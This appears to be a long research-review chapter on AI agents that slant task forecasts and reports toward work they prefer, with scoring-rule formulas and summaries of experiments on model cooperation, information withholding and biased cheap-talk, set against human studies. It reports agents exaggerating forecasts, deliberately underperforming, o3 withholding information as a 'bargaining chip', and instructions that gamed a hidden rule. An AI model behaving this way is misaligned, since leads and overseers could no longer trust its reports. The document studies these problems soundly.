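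The agent can convey more detail when its bias is smaller. With a bias of 1 point, its reports can distinguish seven intervals, and with a bias of 25 points or more, they can convey nothing. These numbers are upper limits because, whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the lead ignores every report. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that the interval equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof.

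The model favors the lead by assuming that she knows her agent's bias. In practice, she rarely knows its size or even its direction, and the agent's preferences may change with the wording of the request. The model also puts her at a disadvantage by assuming that the agent loses nothing by lying, which is not true if the agent expects someone to compare its forecasts with the results.

### Why scoring the forecasts is not enough

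The obvious way to discourage lying is to score each forecast once the result is known. The squared-error rule described earlier rewards an agent most for stating its true chance of success, provided that the forecast affects nothing but the score. That condition fails when the lead also uses the forecast to assign work.

Let p be the agent's true chance of success and r the chance it reports. Y is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent pays a penalty of s(r − Y)², where s is the weight of the penalty. It also gains v for each unit of reported probability, because a higher forecast makes it more likely to get a job it wants. Its expected payoff is:

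vr − s[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The last term doesn't depend on the report. Raising r slightly gains the agent v and costs it 2s(r − p), so the best report is where the two are equal:

r = p + v/(2s)

The agent therefore exaggerates by v/(2s), no matter how well the scoring rule is designed. If s is 1 and v is 0.5 for a refactoring, the agent forecasts 75% for a job with a 50% chance. If the agent would rather avoid clean-ups, v is negative for them, and a v of −0.1 turns a 70% chance into a 65% forecast. These are the numbers from the opening example, in which the lead picked the wrong job.

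The formula also gives the preference gap that the agent's incentives produce:

preference gap = (v_P − v_D)/(2s)

Here v_P is the agent's gain per unit on preferred tasks, and v_D is its gain per unit on dispreferred ones. If an agent wants every task equally, v_P equals v_D, so it exaggerates on all tasks and there is no gap between the two kinds. This looks like general overconfidence, but it comes from an incentive. In the example, the gap is 0.6/2, or 30 points.

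### A heavier penalty

Doubling s to 2 halves the exaggeration. The forecasts become 62.5% for the refactoring and 67.5% for the clean-up, so the lead now picks the right job. The bias never disappears, but the lead only needs to make it smaller than the real difference between the jobs. In this case, any s above 1.5 is enough.

A heavier penalty has limits, though, because the lead can score a forecast only if somebody does the job. Suppose only one clean-up in ten goes ahead, whatever the agent forecasts. The agent's expected penalty on clean-ups is then a tenth as large, which makes its understatement ten times larger. Even with s at 2, it would report 45% for the clean-up and 62.5% for the refactoring, and the lead would pick the wrong job again. She could correct this by making the penalty on clean-ups ten times heavier, but she would also have to ensure that some go ahead, for example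 by assigning a few jobs at random.

The penalty can also discourage effort if the agent that made the forecast does the work. Given a forecast of r, succeeding instead of failing changes the agent's score by:

s(2r − 1)

This is positive for forecasts above 50% and negative for forecasts below it. An agent that put its chance at 20% loses 0.6s by succeeding, so a heavier penalty gives it a stronger reason to fail. The lead would see low forecasts that matched the outcomes. A payment for success could outweigh this effect but would have to grow with the penalty. The agent's work can therefore get worse under a scoring rule that makes its reports more honest.

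The penalty for hiding evidence may also be limited. In the 2013 version of Blanes i Vidal and Möller's model, a sufficiently harsh punishment makes everyone honest, and the sharing problem persists only because members can't lose more than they have. For an AI agent, the penalty is limited to what a developer can change through training or a lead can change through future assignments, and both may have little influence in a single conversation.

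### Separating the estimator from the one who gains

Reducing v also shrinks v/(2s). If the estimator gains nothing from a high or low forecast, v is zero and its best report is p, even when the penalty is light. If the estimator also doesn't do the work, it can't fail on purpose to make its forecast come true.

The lead could ask one agent for the forecasts and give the work to another. But the forecaster may then lack what the other agent knows about its own abilities or has learned from already starting the work. Separating the roles also doesn't remove ordinary overconfidence, which the separate estimators in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment still showed.

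Using a separate estimator may not remove the preference either. If the estimator is another copy of the same model and prefers that refactorings go ahead regardless of who does them, its v isn't zero. A model with different preferences would be a better choice. Hiding the purpose of the forecast would also help, because the formula assumes that the estimator knows what it stands to gain.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a related division of labour for splitting a fixed budget among the agents working on the stages of a project, such as planning, coding and testing. In the direct approach, one agent decides the split. In the alternative, which they credit to Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, a dedicated agent only estimates the quality that each level of spending would produce on each task. An algorithm then finds the split that gives the highest overall quality. This is a version of the knapsack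 problem, in which someone with a bag of fixed size chooses how much of each material to pack.

This division of work suits the agents' abilities. In early experiments, they could tell tasks apart and predict the resources each one needed, but they couldn't always turn these predictions into the best allocation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that the algorithm kept more of the quality achieved with an unlimited budget than the agent that allocated directly did. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of unconstrained spending and as the projects became harder.

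The comparison shows that an algorithm can be better at arithmetic than the agent that supplies its inputs. It doesn't test whether the agent favours some tasks, and letting an algorithm decide wouldn't prevent that bias. An estimator that liked refactoring could draw a steeper curve for it, and a fixed rule would make it easy to predict how this would change the decision. The lead therefore needs an estimator with nothing to gain from the decision, as well as an algorithm to make it.

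A biased estimate does less harm when the lead divides a budget between tasks than when it assigns everything to one. Suppose two tasks are equally useful and each produces quality equal to the square root of its share of the budget, so the best split is half each. If the estimator overstates one curve by 25%, the algorithm gives that task 61% of the budget, but total quality falls by less than 1%. A moderate error in the split wastes little because the first hours on a neglected task are worth more than the last hours on a favoured one.

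### Testing whether an agent has anything to gain

This argument assumes that an agent weighs what it gains against what it loses. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against applying economic models to AI agents too readily, because developers can't be sure what an agent is optimising. Training may have given it a different goal from the one they intended, and nobody can determine v by inspecting the model.

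The scoring formula suggests a way to estimate how much an agent exaggerates. An agent's overestimate is the sum of an honest error, which doesn't depend on the penalty, and an exaggeration of v/(2s), which shrinks as the penalty grows. A researcher could ask for the same forecasts under a light penalty and under one twice as heavy, which halves the exaggeration. If an agent overestimates by 25 points under the first and 15 under the second, the exaggeration has fallen from 20 points to 10, and the other 5 points are honest error. An agent that overestimates by 25 points under both may have nothing to gain from exaggerating, or it may be ignoring the penalty. To tell these apart, the researcher would first have to show that the agent's reports respond to the penalty at all, for example by offering it an explicit bonus for high forecasts and checking that a heavier penalty reduces the exaggeration.

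## How AI agents share information and exert effort

Researchers have put language models into small games with stated payoffs to see whether AI agents weigh gains against costs, as the economic models assume. The games test separately whether an agent makes the effort to find out the facts, passes them on and reports them accurately, all of which a team lead needs. None of the games measures which tasks the models prefer.

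### Paying to warn a partner

In Malenfant's game, two agents each pick one option from their own short list. Every option has a visible value, and one option on each list is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can pay to find out which of its partner's is. In one example, an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2 points. The 13-point option is unsafe, so the right choice is the 8-point one, but the agent will learn this only if its partner checks and warns it.

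Before choosing, each agent takes one of two actions. It can answer an easy question, such as which of its options has the lowest value, and collect a reward of 0.35. Or it can query, which means paying 0.10 and giving up the easy reward to learn its partner's unsafe option. An agent that queries can then post a warning on a shared board. Each agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. If warnings always work and unwarned agents always choose wrongly, one agent's payoffs are:

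| | Partner queries | Partner takes the easy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent takes the easy reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do better if both query than if neither does. But an agent that queries gains only 0.05 if its partner also queries, and loses 0.45 if its partner doesn't. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will.

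An agent's choice in this game mixes its opinion of its partner with its willingness to pay for the partner's benefit. To isolate the willingness, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always cooperated. A query now guaranteed the team reward, and taking the easy reward ruled it out. The experiment then varied the cost of a query, k, and the agent's share of the team reward, α. The whole team reward was worth 1. The agent's two payoffs are:

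query: α + 0.15 − k

easy reward: 0.35 + 0.15

Querying pays the agent when:

α > 0.35 + k

With a query fee of 0.10, the agent benefits from querying only if it gets more than 45% of the team reward. If it gets 30%, querying earns it 0.30 but loses it 0.45 (the fee plus the easy reward it gives up), so it ends up 0.15 worse off while its partner gains 0.70. The agent has a reason not to query even though querying would make the pair 0.55 better off, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

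Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. Three models switched from the easy reward to querying close to the predicted point:

| Model | Average distance from the predicted share | Queries when the share was 0.05 too low | Queries at the predicted share | Queries when the share was 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |
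| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

For example, when the formula put the switch at a share of 45%, GPT-5.6 Sol typically switched within a point or two of it. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 never switched and queried more than half the time at every cost and share. Muse Spark did respond to the incentive, querying 23 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones, while the difference for Fable 5 was under 5 points.

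### Understanding, self-interest and cooperation

Malenfant also tested whether the models could identify which action would leave them better off. Nemotron-3 Ultra answered correctly 99.7% of the time, and the other four models always did. So Fable 5 did not miscalculate when it queried in nearly all the decisions where doing so left it worse off, as described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of such decisions. In their written explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner away from an unsafe choice.

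The figure for Opus 4.8 is hard to reconcile with its row in the table. It queried only 15% of the time when its share was 0.05 too low, so it must have queried more than 46% of the time when its share was even lower and its loss was larger. An agent guided by its own payoff would query less as its loss grew. Malenfant interprets this to mean that Opus 4.8 follows its payoff near the switching point but has a broader policy of putting safety first.

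The experiment therefore needs separate measures of whether a model understands the payoffs, whether it acts on its own payoff, and whether it cooperates. A test of cooperation alone can be very misleading. In the full game, where both agents ran on the same model and a query cost 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol queried every time and every team succeeded, while Fable 5 queried 27% of the time and no team succeeded. Sol looks like the better colleague in these results, but with the scripted partner it refused to query as soon as its share fell slightly too low, whereas Fable 5 nearly always queried.

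Fable 5 may have been generous with the scripted partner because its help was certain to work. In the full game, its partner was another copy of Fable 5, which rarely queried, so paying for a warning was usually a waste. Confusion is another possible explanation, since about half of its agents in the full game broke the output format rules at some stage.

Sol also behaved differently in the two versions. In the full game, querying stops being in an agent's own interest once it costs more than 0.15, because the agent can take the easy reward and still benefit from its partner's warning. The pair still does better if both query, as long as the cost stays below 0.30. Between these two costs, Sol still queried in almost 80% of cases, which was closer to the joint interest than to its own. Perhaps it followed its private payoff so exactly in the scripted version because that experiment varied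 Sol's own share.

Because of these differences, the scoring penalties described earlier may affect agents differently. A heavier penalty for inaccurate forecasts would probably change the reports of an agent that behaves as Sol did with the scripted partner, but it might not change Fable 5's reports, which might not need changing.

### Larger groups

The team reward is harder to win in larger groups because every member's final choice has to be correct. In a group of ten, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should query only if it is about 98.8% sure that each of the other nine will choose correctly. Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time in pairs, 38% in groups of five and 15% in groups of ten. This fits the theory that members of larger teams have less reason to put in effort for the others.

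Sol, by contrast, still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten. If nine partners each query 96% of the time, all nine do so only about 69% of the time, well short of the 90% that would make querying worthwhile. An agent that knew this and cared only about itself would have taken the easy reward. The group of ten succeeded in 69% of games, though nearly every agent in it queried.

### Information that doesn't arrive

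An agent that gathers information can still fail to pass it on. When querying was free, Fable 5 queried 56% of the time, but only 6% of its agents received a correct warning and then made the right choice. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open-weight model, queried 78% of the time but passed on usable information only 9% of the time. Formatting errors probably explain some of this, because warnings had to match a fixed pattern. If a coding agent inspects customer records but leaves the findings out of its report, its lead knows no more than if the agent had never looked.

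A team can also do well without sharing information. In the main version of the game, the option with the highest value was always the unsafe one, but agents were not told this. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions based on its scores. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its querying fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions were to skip the option with the highest value and take the next one.

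Malenfant then kept these instructions and changed the rule. When the unsafe option had no connection with value, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-value option was unsafe, it fell to zero. A lead who saw only the first results would have thought that the agents were reliably warning each other. Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, rewards a query only if it improves the result under every possible arrangement of the hidden facts. After CREDIT training, Muse Spark queried and succeeded every time under all three rules.

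The prompt always stated the payoffs, so the game shows how models treat a stated interest. The closest it comes to showing an unstated preference is Fable 5's willingness to lose reward for its partner's sake, which the payoffs gave it no reason to do. But the dangerous option was labeled "unsafe", and a model trained to avoid harm may react to that word in a way it wouldn't react to a task about duplicate customer records. The agents also had only one kind of fact to look up, so the game can't show whether an agent checks less carefully when it dislikes the work.

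### When sharing costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied a setting in which agents lost nothing by helping one another. Ten agents running on the same model worked for 20 rounds in an invented company. The company had 100 pieces of information, such as regional sales figures, and each agent started with some of them. Every agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four pieces, mostly held by other agents. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request information, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, free of charge. Each finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it and nothing for the agents that had supplied the information.

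The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. The obvious way to do this was to request everything missing, send everything requested and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A script that did this completed 204 tasks. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 161. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, while o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 103. General capability didn't predict performance, although eight models were too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

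A low total could mean that agents kept information to themselves, or that they were bad at asking for it and submitting their work. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the exchange. In one condition, the system sent every necessary request, and agents decided whether to answer. In another, the system answered every request truthfully, and agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. The table gives the results as a percentage of the script's 204 tasks.

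| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 reached 95% when the system did the sharing, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15% when the system did the asking. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at getting the information it needed.

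The conclusion is less secure for o3-mini, which completed 50% of the possible tasks when it had to make its own requests and 17% when the system made them. Relieving agents of that work, whether or not they were willing to do it, shouldn't make them do so much worse, so the automated requests must have changed something else. The system sent requests to every holder of every missing piece in every round, which may have overwhelmed the agents. Withholding also can't explain all of o3's shortfall, because with requests automated, its agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces.

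In every round, the agents had to write down their private thoughts. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for language about withholding and bargaining, and found it in 39% of o3's entries, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market and an agent could get any piece by asking. The entries are evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately, but they provide only some evidence that GPT-5-mini did and almost none that o3-mini did.

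### Instructions, bonuses and hidden progress

Yadav and colleagues then tested three remedies separately. One stated the best policy in the prompt: request what you need, send what others ask for, and submit immediately. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output to 157 tasks and raised o3's by 83% and DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Another paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%, but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already sharing.

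According to Yadav and colleagues, explicit instructions help models that lack competence, and bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. The results for o3 fit this account well, but those for GPT-5-mini fit it poorly. Yadav and colleagues class GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. The instructions told agents to send information when asked, so they could have increased willingness too. Perhaps GPT-5-mini had not understood that "cooperate" meant giving information away without getting any back.

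The remaining remedy was to hide how the other agents were doing. Normally, every agent could see a board with everyone's revenue, which might encourage competition. Without the board, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3-mini's by 29%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. GPT-4.1-mini's more than doubled, though only from 12 tasks to 25. The change also removed public system messages and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts, so competition may not explain any of these effects.

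A lead could easily copy the explicit instructions, for example by telling the coding agent to list every problem it found in both jobs. The bonus is harder to copy because Yadav and colleagues' system had access to the true value of each piece of information, while a lead often can't verify a warning about a job.

The prompt in this experiment stated the shared goal but didn't tell o3 to bargain or offer a reward for sharing or withholding information. o3's behaviour is therefore better evidence of a model's own tendencies than a response to stated payoffs would be, but it doesn't show what the tendency is. The model might have been trying to finish ahead of the others, or it might have treated the exchange as a negotiation because people who trade information in its training data often do. Every task was worth the same and needed the same kind of work, so the experiment couldn't reveal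 a preference among tasks.

Some missing feasibility reports may also have an innocent explanation, since the agents in this experiment left requests unanswered even when they gained nothing by staying silent. If the coding agent never mentions that the customer records are in better shape than they look, the lead might suspect it of avoiding the clean-up. Before attributing its silence to a preference, she would need to check whether it is equally silent about good news on refactorings.

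### Reports from an agent with a stake

When an agent does report, it may distort the facts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by having language models play the biased sender in the cheap-talk model from the previous section. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, all now well behind the best models. Each prompt gave the true value on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the sender's bias and its payoff rule. The researchers collected 12,000 messages across five bias sizes and 200 true values.

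In the team lead's problem, the true value is the best share of the week to spend on refactoring, and the bias is how much more than that the agent wants to spend. The information score in the table is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the true value and 1 if they always show which twentieth of the scale it is in.

| Agent's bias (percentage points) | Typical report when the true share is 50% | Information in the models' reports | Information in the best equilibrium |
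|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50.7% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 53.2% | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 56.1% | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 58.2% | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues derived the typical reports by fitting a straight line to the messages at each level of bias. The models reported truthfully when they had no bias, but otherwise gave a precise number that was too high, by an amount that grew with the bias.

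The models inflated their reports once, by an amount close to their bias, instead of giving the rough ranges that the equilibrium predicts. Their messages therefore carried between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. A lead who knows that her agent is biased upward by 12 points could correct its reports and get quite close to the truth. If she takes the reports at face value, her decision will include most of that bias.

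Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as revealing too much, and partly as an excess of truthfulness. The messages are indeed informative, but a report of 58% is still false when the agent knows that the answer is 50%. Whether the false report does any harm depends on how much the lead knows about her agent.

The findings have two weaknesses. The researchers had planned to measure excess information mainly by counting the distinct steps in the models' reports, but the count was about two at every level of bias, including zero, where the models revealed everything. This measure clearly didn't work, so the conclusion depends on the information score, which they had intended as a check. Llama 3.3 70B also failed to understand the game. It answered one of 15 comprehension questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 and GPT-4o answered 13. The results were much the same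 without Llama.

The researchers also told the model in some prompts to maximise its own payoff, and in others that accurate and honest communication was important. The information score hardly differed between the two framings. But this score can't detect a constant exaggeration, because a listener can subtract it, so an honesty instruction could have made the numbers more accurate without changing the score much. The fitted lines are consistent with this. For a true value in the middle of the scale, the average overstatement was only about two thirds to four fifths of the bias, so some messages were closer to the truth than others. Comparing the average overstatement under each framing would show whether the more accurate messages came from the honesty prompts.

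The game also allowed only one message and gave the models no feedback. An agent that learns from the results of many reports could discover that its lead subtracts a fixed amount from each one, and start inflating them by more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned this game by reinforcement. The agents' messages also tended to carry less information as the bias grew.

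The prompt stated the bias as a number, which makes the experiment precise but unlike the lead's situation. A coding agent that likes refactorings has no instruction telling it that it wants 12 points more than is right. The models' accuracy at zero bias doesn't show how such an agent would behave, since those prompts told the model that its interests matched the listener's. A researcher could run the same game without mentioning a bias, using real pairs of refactoring and clean-up jobs with a known best split, and models whose preferences she had already measured. If models that prefer refactorings gave refactorings too large a share, and models that prefer clean-ups gave refactorings too small a share, the size of the difference would estimate the bias that comes from the models' own preferences.

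## How AI agents differ from human team members

People also slant their reports, and a team lead who has managed engineers will probably judge a coding agent's forecasts by that experience. Psychologists and economists have measured how people explain their results, forecast their work and pitch their projects, but seldom with the same tasks as the tests of AI agents described so far. As a result, only some of the differences between people and agents are supported by measurements, and the others by argument.

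### How far people slant their reports

The largest body of human evidence is about how people explain results. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of this. People tended to attribute good events to internal, lasting and general causes ("I'm good at this"), and bad events to causes that were none of these ("the brief was unclear that week"). The average difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation of a good event would be more internal than one of a bad event about three times in four. Nearly every sample showed the bias, but its size was 1.05 in US samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

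Explanations of past work also affect forecasts of new work. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) studied people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. It asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and only 29.7% finished by their best estimate. More than half missed even the date they gave for the case where everything went as badly as possible. The average delay leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

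The students' forecasts could still have helped a lead guess which thesis would be finished first, because students who predicted later dates generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77). The coding agents' forecasts described earlier were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures, though that is probably harder than ranking people by how much work they have left.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. These participants were just as optimistic as the others, which makes it less likely that people were only trying to look good. They underestimated the time for school projects by 4.9 days and for personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, by 4.2 days. The similar errors look more like general overconfidence than favouritism towards tasks the students liked, although the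 researchers did not ask which tasks those were.

In a third study, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and 7% were about relevant past experience. When they explained earlier projects that had run late, they tended to cite outside, temporary and specific causes. Such flattering explanations make past delays seem irrelevant to the next project, so the psychologists' kind of self-serving bias helps to sustain the economists' kind. In a fourth study, the optimism disappeared when people were made to connect their past experiences with their predictions. According to *Backward planning*, later research has found that people also underestimate how long work tasks will take.

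Kogan and colleagues tested whether people also overrate the chances of a group they belong to. Six-person groups competed in pairs to solve packing puzzles. Each member of the winning group received 40 Swiss francs, and each member of the losing group received 10. Members privately estimated the chance that their group had won and could earn up to 10 francs for accuracy. They then received a hint that was right two times in three. A member who had said 60% should have moved to 75% after a good hint and to 43% after a bad one. Participants generally adjusted their estimates too little, especially after bad news, and were overconfident even before the hint. People who competed alone showed similar biases, and a market in which members could bet on the result didn't reduce these biases.

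In a second study, Kogan and colleagues found that the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome played a large role in this bias, rather than the wish to think well of one's ability. So an engineer could overrate a project because she would enjoy its success, even if she got no credit for it.

### What people say about their own projects

These studies test estimates, which participants had little reason to misreport. *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) tested reports. Two advisers each saw privately whether their own project was good (worth $10) or poor (usually worth $2), then reported "High" or "Low" to a decision maker. The decision maker could take one project or reject both. If both were rejected, the advisers drew new projects and tried again. An adviser earned the project's value if the decision maker took it, and nothing otherwise.

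Suppose 90% of projects are poor and the other adviser is honest. An adviser who lies about a poor project gets it accepted 95% of the time, because the rival says "High" only 10% of the time and a tie is a coin toss. The lie therefore earns 0.95 × $2, or $1.90. An adviser who tells the truth earns something only if the rival's project is also poor. The game then starts again with an even chance of winning $10, so honesty earns 0.9 × $5, or $4.50. In general, honesty pays for two advisers when:

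l < rh / (1 + r)

Here l is the value of a poor project, h is the value of a good one, and r is the chance that a project is poor. In the example, honesty is worthwhile as long as l is at most $4.74.

Theory predicts a sudden switch from honesty to lying at that point, but people changed gradually. The regression for the first experiment implies that advisers with poor projects told the truth about 85% of the time when the project was worth $2, 74% when it was worth $3.50, and 51% when it was worth $5. When the project was worth $2, adding a third adviser lowered honesty to 72%. The theory predicts this drop because a rival is then more likely to win while an honest adviser waits.

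Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues summarise their results as honesty rates of 70% to 80% when honesty pays and 40% to 50% when it doesn't. At least one condition breaks this pattern. When 75% of projects were poor, honesty would have earned $3.75 and lying $1.75, but only 51% of reports were truthful. People's honesty therefore responds only loosely to payoffs. The economists suggest that some people dislike lying or return the honesty they expect from others. Advisers who expected their rivals to lie responded more sharply to the payoffs. Honesty declined slowly when participants played ten rounds with changing partners.

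The advisers in the study closely resemble an agent that pitches the refactoring to its lead, but their motive was money from the experimenters. The study doesn't show what people say about work they simply like.

In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had 307 students pick one of two rule-following tasks, then gave them 60 seconds to type 20 letters according to the rule. The harder task in each pair paid more for success ($9 against $5, or $11 against $6.50), and failure always paid $1. Students chose the task with the higher expected payoff about 75% of the time. When they chose wrong, they always picked a task that was too hard.

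The students weren't overconfident on average. They overestimated their own scores on a reasoning test about as often as they underestimated them. But those who overestimated their scores were more likely to pick the harder task. The probability was 21 percentage points higher for students who overestimated by two points than for those who underestimated by two, a range that covers 87% of the students. Choosing harder tasks can therefore reflect misjudged ability rather than a preference for hard work. This ambiguity also affects tests of agents.

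### How models and people compare in games

A more direct comparison puts people and models in the same situation. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews research that does this with strategic games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Models tended to be fairer and more cooperative than people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Models did worse than people in games that required coordination. In a simulated market, models behaved more alike than people did.

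The review's human baseline is weak. Teo, an independent researcher, counts 15 studies that directly compare models with people, but two entries in the review's table have no human participants, and many others take their human figures from earlier experiments. Published abstracts rarely gave the size of the difference between models and people, and most of the named models date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period. No player in the games has to say whether a job can be done.

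Teo proposes that people play the textbook strategy with a correction that reflects limited thinking, while a model plays the textbook strategy alone because the solution was in its training data. The prisoner's dilemma result is hard to reconcile with this. The textbook strategy in a single round is to betray, so a model that cooperates 65% of the time is further from it than people are. Models also departed from the textbook strategy in the cheap-talk game described earlier.

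*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 240 tasks that depend on teamwork. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone, so a low score reflects how it works with others. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100.

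Wu and colleagues did not test people on this benchmark, arguing that a person would know that a conflict was only a test and how to score well, although models often recognise tests too. They instead compared models with human results from the studies behind six of the tasks. On three of these, every model succeeded in every run, outperforming the people. On a task that required a group to work out who caused a car crash, every frontier model found the right driver, compared with 93% of human groups. But when a teammate went quiet, models succeeded in only 20% of runs.

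One study's comparisons of AI models with people are loose. It compared models' behavior in a simulation with a survey in which 79% of 1,013 nurses and doctors said they would speak up if a doctor pushed for a procedure without a recent blood test. Answering the survey had no consequences for them. The study also compared negotiations, where only 1 of 13 human pairs found the deal with the highest combined value, while frontier models found it in 24% of runs. However, the people were bargaining for their own points, whereas the models' goal was the best deal for both sides. Some models may be better teammates than most people, but these comparisons can't establish that.

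In the benchmark's conflict tasks, frontier models asked about a pushy teammate's needs in 99% of runs, then accepted that teammate's worse deal in 81%. An agent might likewise agree with a lead who insists that the refactoring must be feasible, even when the agent has reason to doubt it. This is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't include feasibility reports.

### Whether incentives align agents as they align people

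Employers use pay to align workers' interests with their own, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives "is less clear and depends on training and fine-tuning". They add that agents lack inherent common sense, values and standards to guide them when instructions are ambiguous.

They nevertheless recommend paying for results. Their model treats an agent as if it maximises the user's payment minus its own costs, partly because the company that provides the agent does. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in Claude Code's work on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, both of which reduced computing use. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to a middle level. This shows that a company's settings can reduce an agent's effort, but not that the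 agent would work harder for more money.

Saig and colleagues designed a contract to encourage an AI system to send tasks to a stronger model. Using data on three models' outputs, they calculated when to inspect an answer and how much to pay for it. The best contract gave the user an expected benefit 14% higher than a simpler contract based only on the answer's length. As described, the calculation assumes that the system responds to payment, which is in doubt.

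The games with stated payoffs test that assumption more directly, and the results differ by model. In Malenfant's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely, while Claude Fable 5 helped its partner almost regardless of the loss to itself. The human advisers fell between these extremes, with honesty dropping from 85% to 51% as lying became worthwhile. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the doubt that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen raise more than it supports the payment model they recommend. Fable 5's generosity also counts against their claim that agents lack values, since training can evidently produce something that works like a value.

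A team lead can also pay an engineer a bonus for accurate forecasts, but a fee for an agent's accurate forecasts goes to the provider and can change the agent's reports only if the provider changes the agent. Within a conversation, the lead has to rely on instructions or a reward stated in the prompt.

### Motive, effort, reputation and memory

The table lists the main differences that could affect reports and says how well evidence supports each one.

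| | Human team member | AI agent | Support for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the motive | Pay, career, self-image, hope for a good outcome | Training and instructions | Measured separately, never on one task |
| Cost of effort | Time and tiredness | Computing that somebody else pays for | Argued |
| Reputation | Stays with the person | Stays with a model's name, which may cover changing models | Argued |
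| Past forecasts | Remembered but often explained away | Available only if someone supplies them | Partly measured |
| Errors of colleagues | Partly shared | Probably almost identical in copies of one model | Argued |
| Trying the same job again | The first attempt changes the second | A fresh copy can start from the same files | Follows from how agents work |

A team lead can often guess a person's motive from the circumstances. For example, an engineer who wants a promotion may prefer the project that managers will notice. An agent's motive is harder to guess but easier to change. Adding a single instruction cut one Qwen model's self-contradictions about its own replacement by more than half. A manager could not expect as much from a sentence in an engineer's job description. But a sentence included in an agent's instructions by accident could have just as large an effect.

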